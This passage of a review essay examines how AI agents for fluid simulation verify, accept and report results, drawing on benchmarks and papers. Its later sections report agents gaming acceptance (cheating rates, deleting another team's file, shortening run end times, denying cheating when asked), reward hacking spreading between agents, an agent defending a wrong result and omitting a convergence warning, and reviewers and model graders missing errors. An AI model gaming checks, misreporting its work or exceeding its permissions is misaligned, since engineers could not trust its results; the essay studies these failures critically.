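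A short calculation would have exposed the problem. Dividing Γ by J_dep gives the rough time needed to cover the foil. With the values from one of the corrected models, that is 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ / 7.1 × 10⁻⁸, or nearly 900 seconds. (This implies an even larger discrepancy than 200.)

Chiang and He call such a result a false summit, meaning that the simulation converges and looks plausible but its physics is wrong. In another example, both the GPT and Claude agents left density out of the equation for methane transport along the tube, where heating changes the gas density about fourfold. This created a false dip in methane that looked like a chemical reaction. Switching off the reactions reveals the mistake, because the methane level should then be the same at both ends.

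The term "silent drift" describes an unchecked value that passes from one stage of the work to the next. For example, GPT set the inlet speed to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and the error remained through 13 prompts. The ratio of the two speeds matches the ratio of the furnace temperature to the inlet temperature, so the agent may have used the wrong temperature. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed.

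This record covers one user and one reactor, and the user classified the failures, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are. It does show that a model's defence of its own work can be worthless as evidence. It is also evidence against relying only on checks written in advance. Chiang and He had set criteria for the final stage, including the range of θ and a limit on the methane imbalance, and the faulty version met both. They proposed the time calculation afterwards.

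### Judging pictures of the flow

Somasekharan and colleagues instead have a model (GPT-5.5) inspect images of the results. After a run finishes, their system chooses which quantities to plot, writes a script to draw them, and passes the images to the model. The model first checks whether the figures are readable, then compares the flow with the request and returns "proceed", "revise" or "rerun".

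In a study of flow over a backward-facing step, this check found an error that didn't appear in the solver's logs. The flow separates at the step and should reattach to the floor downstream, but the system's analysis script gave the same negative reattachment distance for three different turbulence models. The language model flagged the script, so the system did not rank the turbulence models. Two general research agents, ARIS and DeepScientist, ranked them on the same task without comparing the results with measurements.

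To measure how well the check works, Somasekharan and colleagues took one good run of each of four flows and planted four kinds of failure in each, making 16 altered cases. They also included the four unaltered runs.

| What they changed | Cases flagged |
|---|---|
| Deleted output that the request needed | 4 of 4 |
| Added a target to the request that the result couldn't meet | 4 of 4 |
| Overwrote result files with zeros | 4 of 4 |
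| Cut the run short | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 |

The abstract reports that the check detected 14 of the 16 failures. But it also flagged every good run, so the only two runs it passed were failures. Flagging every run would have caught all 16 failures with no more false alarms.

Somasekharan and colleagues attribute the false alarms on good runs to requests that mentioned results missing from the test's small set of figures, and they expect fewer false alarms in normal use. Their explanation is plausible, but the model may have flagged some of the altered cases for the same reason. The test therefore can't show whether the check distinguishes good runs from bad ones. Eight of the planted failures were missing or zeroed files, which an ordinary program can find with less computation.

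In the two cases the check missed, the run had ended after about a tenth of its proper length or less, and the end time in the settings had been changed to match. The images therefore showed a simulation that had run to its stated end. Somasekharan and colleagues recommend running a fixed test for drift before the model examines the images. Images of the cube's sideways velocity at four different times looked almost identical while the side force was growing, which supports this recommendation.

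### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The best argument for letting a model judge a run is that it can cover more kinds of flow than written contracts do. CFD Forge has contracts for two families of flow, and its agent has to refuse anything else. Someone has to write a new contract for each additional family, and most users will ask for flows that have none. A model can at least examine an unfamiliar flow and detect that something is odd, as it did with the negative distances. It is easy to write a rule for a known mistake, but nobody can list every mistake beforehand.

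Fixed rules give the same result for the same input, and no argument can change it. The model that read the cube's evidence gave two different diagnoses for identical input, even at the setting meant to make its answers most consistent. Models can also raise so many false alarms that an engineer would soon stop reading the warnings. The image check flagged all four good runs, and the reviewing model that Taverniers and colleagues tried had the same fault.

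However, an agent can satisfy a fixed rule without achieving the rule's purpose. Somasekharan and colleagues had their system search for a change to the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model that would bring the computed friction on a hilly wall closer to a highly detailed reference simulation. After 44 attempts, it had reduced the error by 7.9 per cent by strengthening or weakening the turbulence in four patches at fixed positions along the hill. A correction tied to positions on one hill is unlikely to help with another shape. They call the correction a candidate and haven't tested it elsewhere.

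The number of contracts overstates the coverage problem, because several of the checks don't depend on the type of flow. The grid convergence index, the effective number of samples and the mass balance work for a bridge as well as for a nozzle. The quantities that matter and the acceptable error do vary between flows. The user can set the acceptable error, and the model can suggest the quantities, which it should do before the run so that the result can't influence the choice. The model may still leave out the important quantity. An agent that has no information that growth should slow as the foil fills up probably won't test for it.

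For now, it is probably safest to let the language model flag problems but never override a failed or missing check. WindPilot, the urban wind agent, already combines programmed checks with a review by a language model. The weight the model's warnings deserve depends on how often they are false alarms. Measuring that would require giving a strong model the same evidence and instructions as the competing system, on flows neither had seen, and counting both the good runs it rejects and the bad runs it accepts. Until then, a system without a contract for the requested flow should run the general checks, report their values and return "inconclusive".

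## What autonomy in fluid simulation requires

The agent in *CFD Forge* can run and correct a simulation without a person but can't accept the result, so it is autonomous in some respects and not in others. It helps to separate four powers:

- acting, which means editing files, running commands and starting the solver without asking first
- choosing the method, such as the solver, turbulence model, mesh and accuracy
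- accepting the result, which means deciding that someone may use the numbers
- changing its own rules, which include the instructions, examples, checks and model weights that shape later runs

A system can have one of these powers without the others. A batch script can run a thousand cases overnight without supervision, but it doesn't choose anything about them. A chatbot can recommend a turbulence model but can't act on the recommendation. Three agents from earlier sections, CFD Forge, PhyNiKCE (Fan and colleagues) and EasyFoam (Yin and colleagues), also divide these powers differently.

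| | PhyNiKCE | CFD Forge | EasyFoam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Yes, with up to 30 rounds of repair | Yes, from a closed list of actions | Yes |
| Choose the method | Yes, with examples that rules select | Barely, since the contract fixes the physical model | Yes, guided by written skills |
| Accept the result | By default, as it has no acceptance step | No, a fixed program decides | Partly, as its checks can trigger more repairs |
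| Change its own rules | No | No | Yes, it revises its skills after completed runs |

Most published scales rank autonomy on a single dimension instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways to build such a scale: by how well the agent performs, by the role the agent plays for the user, or by the role left to the user. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) grades chemistry agents by what they are allowed to decide. At its second level, an agent uses computed evidence to revise its plan or decide when to stop. At the third it also carries out physical experiments, and at the fourth it controls the research agenda. All three CFD agents would probably be at the second level, so the scale can't distinguish an agent that accepts its own results from one that isn't allowed to.

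### What NASA asked for in 2014

NASA wanted more automation in CFD long before language models could write a case. *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick, Khodadoust and colleagues, 2014) drew on a workshop and a survey with more than 150 responses to set goals for the agency. One engineer should be able to set up, run and interpret a large set of related simulations in, say, 24 hours, without managing each one. The engineer would specify the required accuracy beforehand. The software would build the mesh, refine it until the solution reached that accuracy, and provide a reasonable estimate of the error in each result.

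In the study's vision of autonomy, the software runs the simulation and chooses much of the numerical method, but the engineer still sets the required accuracy and interprets the results. The software doesn't need to be able to change its own rules.

Slotnick and colleagues also listed the obstacles. Meshing programs often failed to produce a valid mesh of a complicated shape on the first attempt. Solvers that converged reliably on simple flows could need a lot of user intervention on complex ones. Engineers had poor estimates of their numerical errors, and the best methods for estimating them failed in chaotic flows, where the estimate grows without limit as the simulation runs. A language model can do much of the work of writing and repairing files, but that doesn't remove any of these obstacles.

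### Completing the request, or asking

An agent that receives an incomplete request has to fill the gaps or ask about them. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows how easily a language model fills them without asking. The paper's agent builds structural models in the finite-element program Abaqus rather than flow simulations, but its users leave out the same kinds of information. Lei, Chen and Zhang asked a language model for a simulation of a cube under compression, and it immediately returned a 193-line script. The script gave the cube 10-millimetre sides and the stiffness of steel, neither of which was in the request.

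MarkovSim starts with a separate agent, which responded to the same request with seven questions, including ones about the cube's size, its material and the load. This agent asks only for what it needs to plan the work. Later stages can ask about details, such as the parameters of a material model, when they become relevant. This seems a sensible way to avoid asking the user too many questions at the start.

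Flow problems appear to be harder in this respect than most. In the clarification tests by Somasekharan and colleagues, the best model recovered all the missing information in under a third of the fluid-mechanics cases. GPT-5.2 asked about 66 per cent of the individual missing items, the highest share of the five models. Instructions help with contradictions. When the prompt told Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for them, the share of fluid-mechanics contradictions that it resolved openly with the user rose by about 18 percentage points.

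Newer models may do much better, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on Yang and Wang's requests, but those concerned structures, not flows.

### Meshing an unfamiliar shape

Meshing was among the hardest steps for the coding agents that Xiao and colleagues tested. Some developers, such as Xu and colleagues with CFDagent, avoid fitted meshes. Others restrict the shapes that users can simulate. AutoFOAM, a newer agent, offers 13 adjustable templates, including a wing section, a cylinder and a simplified car, but can't read an engineer's design files.

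According to Slotnick and colleagues, design files often contain small gaps between surfaces, which don't matter for manufacturing but leave the mesh without a closed boundary. The files can also contain far more detail than the simulation needs. Someone has to decide which details to remove, and this depends on the flow. A small step in a surface may make no difference to the drag of a lorry, but on a smooth wing it can make the flow turbulent much earlier. An agent that simplifies the shape without considering the flow could therefore change the simulation's result.

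### Buying enough accuracy

A finer mesh usually gives a more accurate answer but always takes more computation, so an agent has to judge how much computation the extra accuracy is worth. *SimulCost* (Cao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 simulators of fluids, solids, heat and plasmas. In each task, the model chooses one numerical setting, such as the number of cells, while the others stay fixed. It succeeds if its result is within a set tolerance of a reference solution. For 11 of the simulators, Cao and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, so the computer's speed made no difference.

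The models attempted 2,643 tasks with a single guess and 2,304 with up to ten tries. On the ten-try tasks, they received the result and the total computation used so far after each try. The baseline was a plain scan, which tries about 20 preset values in turn until the result stops changing by more than the tolerance.

| Model | One guess | One guess, strictest tolerance | Up to ten tries | Cost of the tries relative to the scan |
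|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62% | 50% | 81% | 1.5 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% | 66% | 2.7 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 34% | 77% | 1.5 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 35% | 68% | 1.7 times |
| Llama-3-70B | 45% | 34% | 71% | 2.3 times |

Giving the model several tries clearly helps, but a short program with no knowledge of physics found suitable settings at lower cost. The cost column covers only successful tasks. Making GPT-5 reason for longer had no significant effect overall.

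The logs record how the models went wrong. In one heat-conduction task, the solver repeats its calculation until an error measure falls below a threshold that the model has to choose. The model chose 0.1, and the solver stopped after one iteration. The test then ran the case again with a threshold ten times smaller, and the solver again stopped after one iteration. The two results were identical, so the test reported convergence and the model stopped there. The model had access to the iteration count and should have suspected a result reached in a single iteration. The automatic check was also at fault, because two runs that stop at the same iteration give the same result even if neither has converged.

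In another task, a model needed an error below 0.0003 and got 0.000307 with a grid spacing of 0.025. It then tried 0.024, 0.023, 0.0245 and 0.0248, although the answer from the scan was 0.01. The reported compute implies that 0.025, 0.0245 and 0.0248 all gave the same 41 by 41 grid, so two of the four extra tries repeated the 0.025 simulation. The model finally declared that 0.000307 met the limit of 0.0003.

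In a flow task, a third model's coarsest grid passed at once, but the model doubled the resolution five more times until the run failed. Total computation rose about 15,000-fold. (The paper gives "over 1500x", but its own figures imply the larger number.) Cao and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the instruction to limit computation. However, the extra runs gave little reason to trust the coarse result, even though it met the task's very loose tolerance. The difference between the results on each grid and the next finer one fell from 0.35 to 0.14, then rose again to 0.26.

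Examples from earlier runs raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success with a single guess by 17 to 29 per cent but made it perform worse when it had several tries, apparently because it stayed close to the values it had seen. Agents that start from a retrieved tutorial could have the same problem.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. The scan also benefits from adjusting only one setting at a time, an advantage it would lose in practice. Searching three settings together, with 20 values for each, would take 8,000 runs. For a single setting such as the mesh, Cao and colleagues recommend that the model call a scanning program to do the search. This seems right, and the grid convergence calculation from the previous section could serve the same purpose.

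### Repairing a fault without undoing earlier work

Repairs can introduce new errors, and Taverniers and colleagues warn that these may stay hidden even when the simulation completes. An agent therefore needs to recheck anything its repair may have affected.

MarkovSim has the most explicit procedure for this. The agent builds its model in steps and tries each step on a temporary copy. It first checks that the commands ran, then reads back properties such as the number of elements, and inspects a picture of the model where numbers aren't enough. The program saves the change only after these checks. If a fault comes from an earlier step, the agent corrects that step, rebuilds whatever depended on it, and compares each affected item with the last version that passed. Like Foam-Agent and ChatCFD, MarkovSim also keeps a record of failed attempts.

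Long runs make this harder, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text and tends to perform worse as the text gets longer. One MarkovSim run took 1,144 model calls. The program therefore replaces the conversation at set points with a summary of about 11,000 tokens that lists the current step and what the model has built so far. Older records stay on disk for the agent to look up.

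Lei and colleagues ran six standard problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10 per cent of the published answer. Of the remaining two runs, one produced no result and one gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the work under the supervision of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played the part of the engineer. Opus reviewed the work at 134 points, about seven per run, and asked for corrections at roughly a fifth of them. Sonnet alone would probably have had fewer than the 16 successes the two models achieved together.

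### Declining a problem

CFD Forge refuses any flow for which it has no contract, and returns "inconclusive" when a required limit is missing. MarkovSim turns to the engineer after a fixed number of failed attempts at a step. Neither method requires the language model to recognise the limits of its own competence. This is an advantage because a list of contracts or a counter of failed attempts is much easier to test than that ability.

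A list works only if the agent classifies the request correctly. If it mistakes the flow over the small supersonic wing from the first section for an ordinary slow flow, the request will appear to be within range.

AutoFOAM lacks even a list of this kind. Neelan and Seshaditya (2026) warn in *AutoFOAM* that the system is less accurate with solvers and shapes it does not support, but they describe no step that rejects such requests. The language model must fill in a form that includes a geometry type, so it may replace an unsupported shape with the nearest supported one.

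There is little evidence on how well models refuse requests without such rules. Every request in the clarification tests had a valid solution, so those tests can't measure refusal. Yang and Wang's set included only three requests that the agent should have refused, too few to support a conclusion.

### Records that let someone else rerun the work

An engineer who wants to check or reuse a simulation needs more than the input files. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, published in September 2026 by a group at Peking University, proposes keeping everything in one case bundle. The bundle contains the OpenFOAM case, the geometry, the scripts for meshing, running and post-processing, the solver logs, a list of the important files and the engineers' review notes.

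The group gives the agent different amounts of freedom at two stages. In Build, the agent develops the case while engineers inspect the mesh, boundary names, physical assumptions and definitions of the reported quantities. In Replay, it applies the approved procedure to new variants, submits the jobs and collects the results. Engineers approve each batch before it starts and review the results before anyone uses them. If a new shape or an unstable run breaks the procedure, the work goes back to Build.

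One test of autonomous simulation used injectors, which spray liquid into a combustion chamber. The simulations used `interFoam`, an OpenFOAM solver for two fluids that don't mix, and did not model combustion. GPT-5.5, working through the coding agent Codex, helped build the first case. An engineer reviewed three injector shapes, checking the mesh, the starting position of the liquid, the progress of the solver and the outputs. The agent then turned the repeated steps into scripts and ran the other 137 shapes on a remote supercomputer. For each shape, the scripts calculated the angle of the spray cone, the thickness of the liquid film and the distance at which it breaks up.

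All 140 simulations finished. The agent fixed several practical problems, such as dropped connections and overlapping job submissions, in the scripts, so the fixes carried over to later variants. In a separate exercise, four other language models each used the bundle to run one injector shape. All four succeeded, using 56 to 145 tool calls per run, with language-model costs of $0.12 to $2.31.

The agent can act more freely in Replay because the scripts already contain the solver, the meshing procedure and the definitions. It has much less to choose, so an error in judgement is less likely. But if the engineers missed a mistake in Build, Replay would repeat it 137 times.

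The evidence mainly shows that the simulations finished. The group confirmed that each solver log reached 0.05 seconds of simulated time and that the expected files existed, but reported no comparison with measured sprays. A meshing procedure that works for three shapes may also produce too coarse a mesh for a fourth with a thinner film, and the completion checks wouldn't detect this.

### An agent that trains on its own scores

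AutoFOAM, published in August 2026, has the fourth power in its strongest form because it retrains its own language model. The model is a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small by current standards. It rewrites the request, extracts the physical values and proposes changes after a failure. Ordinary code chooses the solver from a table and handles most of the other steps. After each run, a program scores the simulation between 0 and 1.

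| What the program looks at | Points |
|---|---|
| Run finishes and residuals fall | 0.40 (0.15 if it runs without converging) |
| Worst residual below 10⁻³ | 0.10 |
| Worst residual below 10⁻⁴ | a further 0.20 |
| Residuals fall steadily | up to 0.10 |
| Error in the mass balance below 10⁻³ | 0.05 |
| Solver agrees with the table | 0.10 |
| Inlet and outlet present | 0.05 |
| Badly skewed mesh angles | −0.10 |
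| Run takes more than 300 seconds | −0.10 |
| Residuals stall | −0.05 |

AutoFOAM uses runs that score above about 0.65 as training data. It also uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, the rejected answer is a failed attempt and the preferred one is the retry that worked.

The score does not compare the flow with a measurement, a known solution or the user's request, so the wing with the wrong wind angle could earn the full 1.00. The points for the right solver are nearly automatic, because the code picks the solver from the same table used for scoring. If the model misclassifies an unsteady flow as steady, the table returns a steady solver, which is scored as correct. The inlet and outlet rule, if applied literally, penalises a correct simulation of a closed box, which has neither. The penalty for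 slow runs favours coarse meshes.

A score like this does limited harm if it only labels finished runs, but its errors can build up once it controls training. Suppose the model extracts the right inlet speed, the run diverges, and a retry with a lower speed finishes. Preference training would then make the wrong speed more likely next time. Neelan and Seshaditya acknowledge a "physics-validation gap", in which a converged run with an entirely wrong drag coefficient can enter the training data. They worry mainly that the training will lack negative examples, but misleading positive examples seem at least as serious a problem.

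To guard against forgetting, AutoFOAM includes a 30 per cent share of the original examples in each round of training, and a new version must pass a test on 110 separate requests before it replaces the old one. The reported results of that test are runs completed, agreement with the solver table and the same score, so an agent that became better at producing converged but wrong simulations could pass.

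The results fit this concern, though they don't prove it. All 110 test cases ran without a fatal error, and the solver matched the expected one in 106. But the average score was only 0.64, so many runs fell short even by the test's own standard. AutoFOAM also uses the test to find the type of solver it handles worst, then generates new training requests of that type. The 110 requests therefore influence the training whose effect they are used to measure. Neelan and Seshaditya say the self-training brought marked improvements, but they give no figures from before it.

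EasyFoam revises itself more cautiously. It changes written skills, which a person can read, and it checks the quantities the user wants as well as convergence. This is a better signal, but it requires something to compare those quantities with. An agent can probably revise its own methods safely only if it can't also revise the test used to judge them, or pass it too easily. Neelan and Seshaditya name an independent check of the physics as their next priority.

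### Which flows current agents can handle

How much of this an agent can do depends heavily on the flow.

| Type of problem | What agents have done | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| New variants of a case that engineers have reviewed | Meshed, ran and post-processed 137 injectors | Acceptance, which engineers kept |
| Fully specified variations on OpenFOAM tutorials | Matched the reference flow in up to 96 per cent of cases | Evidence on incomplete requests |
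| Two-dimensional flow past one obstacle | Built usable meshes and obtained plausible flows | Routine estimates of mesh error |
| The nozzle and supersonic step in CFD Forge | Ran and corrected cases, with a fixed program accepting or rejecting them | Tight limits on mesh error, and other flows |
| EasyFoam's harder tasks, such as a car or a stirred reactor | Finished 72 of 100 | Right answers, as only six passed every check |
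| Complicated three-dimensional shapes from design files | Ran injector shapes after engineers had approved the procedure | Unsupervised clean-up and meshing |

Agents are best at writing, running and repairing simulation cases, and they can do so for many kinds of case. They also leave usable records when the harness requires it. They choose methods well where a close example exists, but much less reliably elsewhere. Automatic acceptance of results has worked only for narrow families of flow, with limits that people set in advance.

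The usual turbulence models poorly predict large regions of separated turbulent flow, such as the air behind a stalled wing. Slotnick and colleagues identified this weakness as the main limit on CFD in aircraft design. Even if an agent set up such a case perfectly, its results would still contain the turbulence model's error.

The injector study comes closest to the large set of simulations that NASA wanted one engineer to manage. NASA also wanted error estimates, but the study gives none for its cone angles.

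## Whether results can be relied on without an expert

Developers often present simulation agents as a way to open CFD to people without training in it. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *RPI Researchers Harness Agentic AI for Smarter, Faster Aerospace Design*, Ling Yue, the lead author of Foam-Agent, credits the system with "lowering the expertise barrier for computational fluid dynamics." Shaowu Pan, the professor who leads the group, is more modest in the same article and expects computers to take over the routine work while people keep the finishing touches and the creative part. Those tasks presumably still require someone who understands the flow.

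Yue is right about a large part of the barrier. Beginners are often stopped by file names, keywords and missing entries, which agents now handle well. The researcher in Chiang and He's study had no training in fluid mechanics and still got a reactor simulation running. Often, no expert is available anyway. A small company without a CFD engineer would otherwise use a handbook formula or build the part and see whether it works, and a rough simulation may well be better than either.

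At one stage, though, that researcher's simulated reaction was about 200 times too fast, and the agent defended the result. Agents help far more with getting an answer than with showing whether it is right.

### The argument for relying on a result

An engineer can often see that a flow looks wrong. Someone without that experience needs an argument instead, and it has to run roughly as follows:

1. The solver solves its equations correctly.
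2. The case describes the problem that the user meant.
3. The numerical error is small enough for the user's purpose.
4. The physical model, including the turbulence model, is accurate enough for this flow.
5. The agent reports anything it couldn't settle.

The last premise limits the damage when one of the others is in doubt. A user who is told that a mesh study was inconclusive can run a finer mesh or ask an engineer, but without that warning will probably just use the result.

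An established solver can usually be trusted, but agents also write their own scripts to analyse its output, and nobody has tested those. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes Paimon, an agent that simulates the motion of individual atoms with LAMMPS, a long-established program. In one test, Paimon had to write a LAMMPS script to measure how far lithium ions drift through a battery electrolyte. In 99 of 100 scripts, the simplest version of the agent chose an option that subtracts the average motion of the ions themselves, when the task called for subtracting the motion of the whole system. LAMMPS ran correctly every time, and the wrong answers would have looked plausible.

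It is much less safe to assume that the case describes the right problem. In MooseBench, 41 to 60 per cent of the runnable files from the original three models described the wrong one. PhyNiKCE did better, with 51 of its 100 runs accurate and ten that finished but solved the wrong problem. The other 39 diverged, gave unphysical results or ran out of repairs. Leaving those aside, about one answer in six (10 of 61) was for the wrong problem.

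A non-expert can also do more to check this premise than any other, by reading a list of the case's physical conditions. They should notice a wrong wind angle, but might miss an unreasonable viscosity.

Estimating the numerical error is mostly arithmetic, which a program can do without an expert. The user has to supply the tolerance, which depends more on the decision than on fluid mechanics. Someone choosing between two wings whose drag differs by 5 per cent needs errors well below 5 per cent. But few agents run a proper mesh study, and the limits that developers set can be loose. CFD Forge's nozzle contract, for instance, accepts a value that is probably about 4 per cent too low. When the results from three meshes don't fit the usual formula, deciding what to do next takes experience.

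### A correct set-up that gives the wrong flow

The premise about the physical model is the hardest to defend, as one of PhyNiKCE's results shows. Fan and colleagues compared the pressures their agent computed on the NACA 0012 wing section with wind-tunnel measurements. At a 15-degree angle of attack, the Spalart–Allmaras and k–ω SST turbulence models agreed closely with the measurements, but the k–ε model didn't. The k–ε run disagreed even though it was stable, it converged, and the agent had set it up as requested.

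Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to a known weakness of the k–ε model. Air speeds up over the front of a tilted wing, then slows towards the back as the pressure rises. The slow air next to the surface has little momentum to overcome this rise. At a steep enough angle, it stops and reverses, and the flow separates from the surface. As this separation spreads, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. The k–ε model typically overestimates turbulent mixing in this region. The extra mixing brings fast air into the slow layer and keeps the simulated flow attached for too long.

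No check inside the run can reveal that the k–ε model is wrong for this flow. Residuals, mesh studies and mass balances only test how well the solver has solved the k–ε equations, and even the exact solution of those equations gives the wrong flow. Comparing the setup with the request doesn't reveal the error either, because the test specified k–ε.

It didn't lower PhyNiKCE's score either. Fan and colleagues took their comparisons from runs they had already counted as accurate, and the full version's 51 accurate runs include two that used k–ε at 15 degrees. The figure therefore overstates how many results a user could have relied on for this wing.

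The comparison for the nozzle is looser. Fan and colleagues compared computed images of the density changes with photographs from an experiment and found the same pattern of shock waves. This is good evidence that the agent set up the right kind of flow, but a user can't judge from it how far off a number such as the thrust might be.

Simulating the wing with several turbulence models would have given reason for doubt, since k–ε disagreed with the other two, but it wouldn't have shown which model was right. Models that share a weakness can also agree on a wrong result, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a measurement.

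The warning has to come from outside the run, but a program could supply it. Engineers have known about this weakness for decades, and the program could include a table of which turbulence models have matched measurements for which kinds of flow. It could then refuse to report lift near stall from a k–ε run, or at least attach a warning. PhyNiKCE has no such table, only its tutorials, 83 of which use k–ε. In these tests the request named the turbulence model, but a non-expert probably wouldn't name one, and an agent that tends to use common settings could easily choose k–ε.

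### What agents leave out of their reports

If an agent can't establish one of these premises, the user needs to know. Park and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone has for CFD. They sort errors by how visible they are. Their example is a simulation that should use a time step of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error, because the run takes longer but the result is still valid. A step of 10 is a loud error, because the simulation crashes. A step of 3 is a silent error, because the simulation finishes and gives plausible but wrong numbers.

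Paimon is a team of specialised agents, with a panel of language models that reviews each step. It calculated how fast lithium ions move through three battery solvents, in 30 complete runs. For comparison, a single agent received the same tools and written instructions.

| Outcome of 30 runs | Paimon | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| No error, or only a benign one | 26 | 17 |
| Loud error | 0 | 1 |
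| Silent error | 4 | 12 |

Paimon did much better, although Park and colleagues caution that they didn't try to build the best possible single agent. Both systems had an expert procedure for this exact calculation, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain the silent errors. A user who asked for a less familiar calculation would probably get more of these errors.

One of Paimon's four silent errors was a failure to warn that a result hadn't converged. The procedure was to extend the simulation if the usual measure of how well a straight line fitted the data was below 0.97. This happened in seven runs. Paimon extended the simulation in three of them. In three others it gave the unconverged number with a warning and recommended a longer run. In the last it gave the number without a warning. The agent had cited the user's wish for a "quick" simulation, which may have encouraged it to stop early.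 The instructions were the same each time, so a user can't assume that an agent that warned about a problem once will do so again.

An agent can also report checks that don't test anything. *FrontierPhysics*, a benchmark by You, Ke and colleagues (2026), gives agents 56 research problems from physicists' own work. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, passed 46 of 168 attempts. Physicists read GPT-6 Astra's attempts and found insufficiently rigorous reasoning in 48 per cent of the failures. One typical form was circular self-verification, where the agent's check depends on the same wrong assumption as its result. An agent would make this mistake if it refined the mesh of the k–ε run and then described the lift as verified. *FrontierPhysics* doesn't report how much of the 48 per cent involved circular self-verification.

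A second language model may not be an independent check. When You and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade the attempts, it was more lenient with models from its own family than the usual grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, had been.

### Agents that cheat

The mistakes described so far were honest ones, but some agents also cheat to get a task accepted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

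An agent could do the equivalent in CFD by shortening the end time in the settings so that an unfinished run counts as complete, or by lowering the inlet speed until the solver stops crashing. We don't know how often agents do this on purpose, and Gray Swan's rates may not carry over to simulation. If they did, 140 runs like those in the injector study would include about one case of cheating with GPT-6.2 Astra and 88 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, but a user who buys a finished product may not know which model it contains.

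Asking the agent whether it cut corners is unlikely to help. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

Automatic acceptance may encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Among those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated.

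This matters for simulation agents that learn from earlier runs. Paimon, for example, can show an agent the record of a similar task it completed before. If that record contains a shortcut, labelling it as rejected may not be enough, and the developer should probably delete it. It also seems wise to hide a few acceptance checks from the agent. Above all, a program should list the failed and missing checks, as in CFD Forge, so that the user doesn't depend on the model to report them.

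### Human analysts also make mistakes

Arguably, all this holds agents to a standard that people don't meet. In a study that the US Food and Drug Administration organised, 28 groups simulated the flow through a simple nozzle with a sudden widening, without seeing the experimental measurements. The velocities they predicted differed widely from one another and from the experiment, especially downstream of the widening. Molecular simulation has the same problem. Park and colleagues cite a comparison in which researchers simulated the same system and got results that differed by more than statistical uncertainty could explain, partly because they had followed different procedures.

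The objection is partly fair. A user should compare an agent with a real engineer who is short of time, not with an ideal one. Agents even have an advantage, because a developer who finds that an agent behaves inconsistently can tighten its instructions for every user at once, which isn't possible with 28 research groups.

But the spread in a blind study is also useful, because readers who see 28 groups disagree about a nozzle learn that the flow is hard to predict. They don't get the same warning from repeated runs of one agent, which share a language model, a set of tutorials and any misconceptions that come with them. The LAMMPS agent chose the wrong option in 99 of 100 scripts. A user who ran it ten times and found that the answers agreed would have become more confident in a wrong result.

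An engineer tends to know which flows are difficult and can say so before starting. The fairest test would give agents and engineers the same problems, with the answers withheld, and compare how often each group was wrong and how often it gave a warning when it was wrong.

### Whether a reviewer closes the gap

A company could let the agent do the work and have a person review the result before anyone uses it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people review an agent's work. The agent in these studies searched the web to answer questions and ran no simulations. The participants all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

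In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed. Simulation agents estimate a missing size or viscosity in much the same way.

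In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of a summary. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two summaries came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap, but several participants said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

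The third study compared the agent's ordinary display with a new one that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below follow from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
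| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Seconds taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 | 230 |

The new display saved time but didn't help participants catch more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and were more confident in doing so with the new one. The ticks beside the requirements may partly explain this. They came from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the reviewer still saw a tick. A simulation report with a line such as "turbulence model: suitable" could have the same effect.

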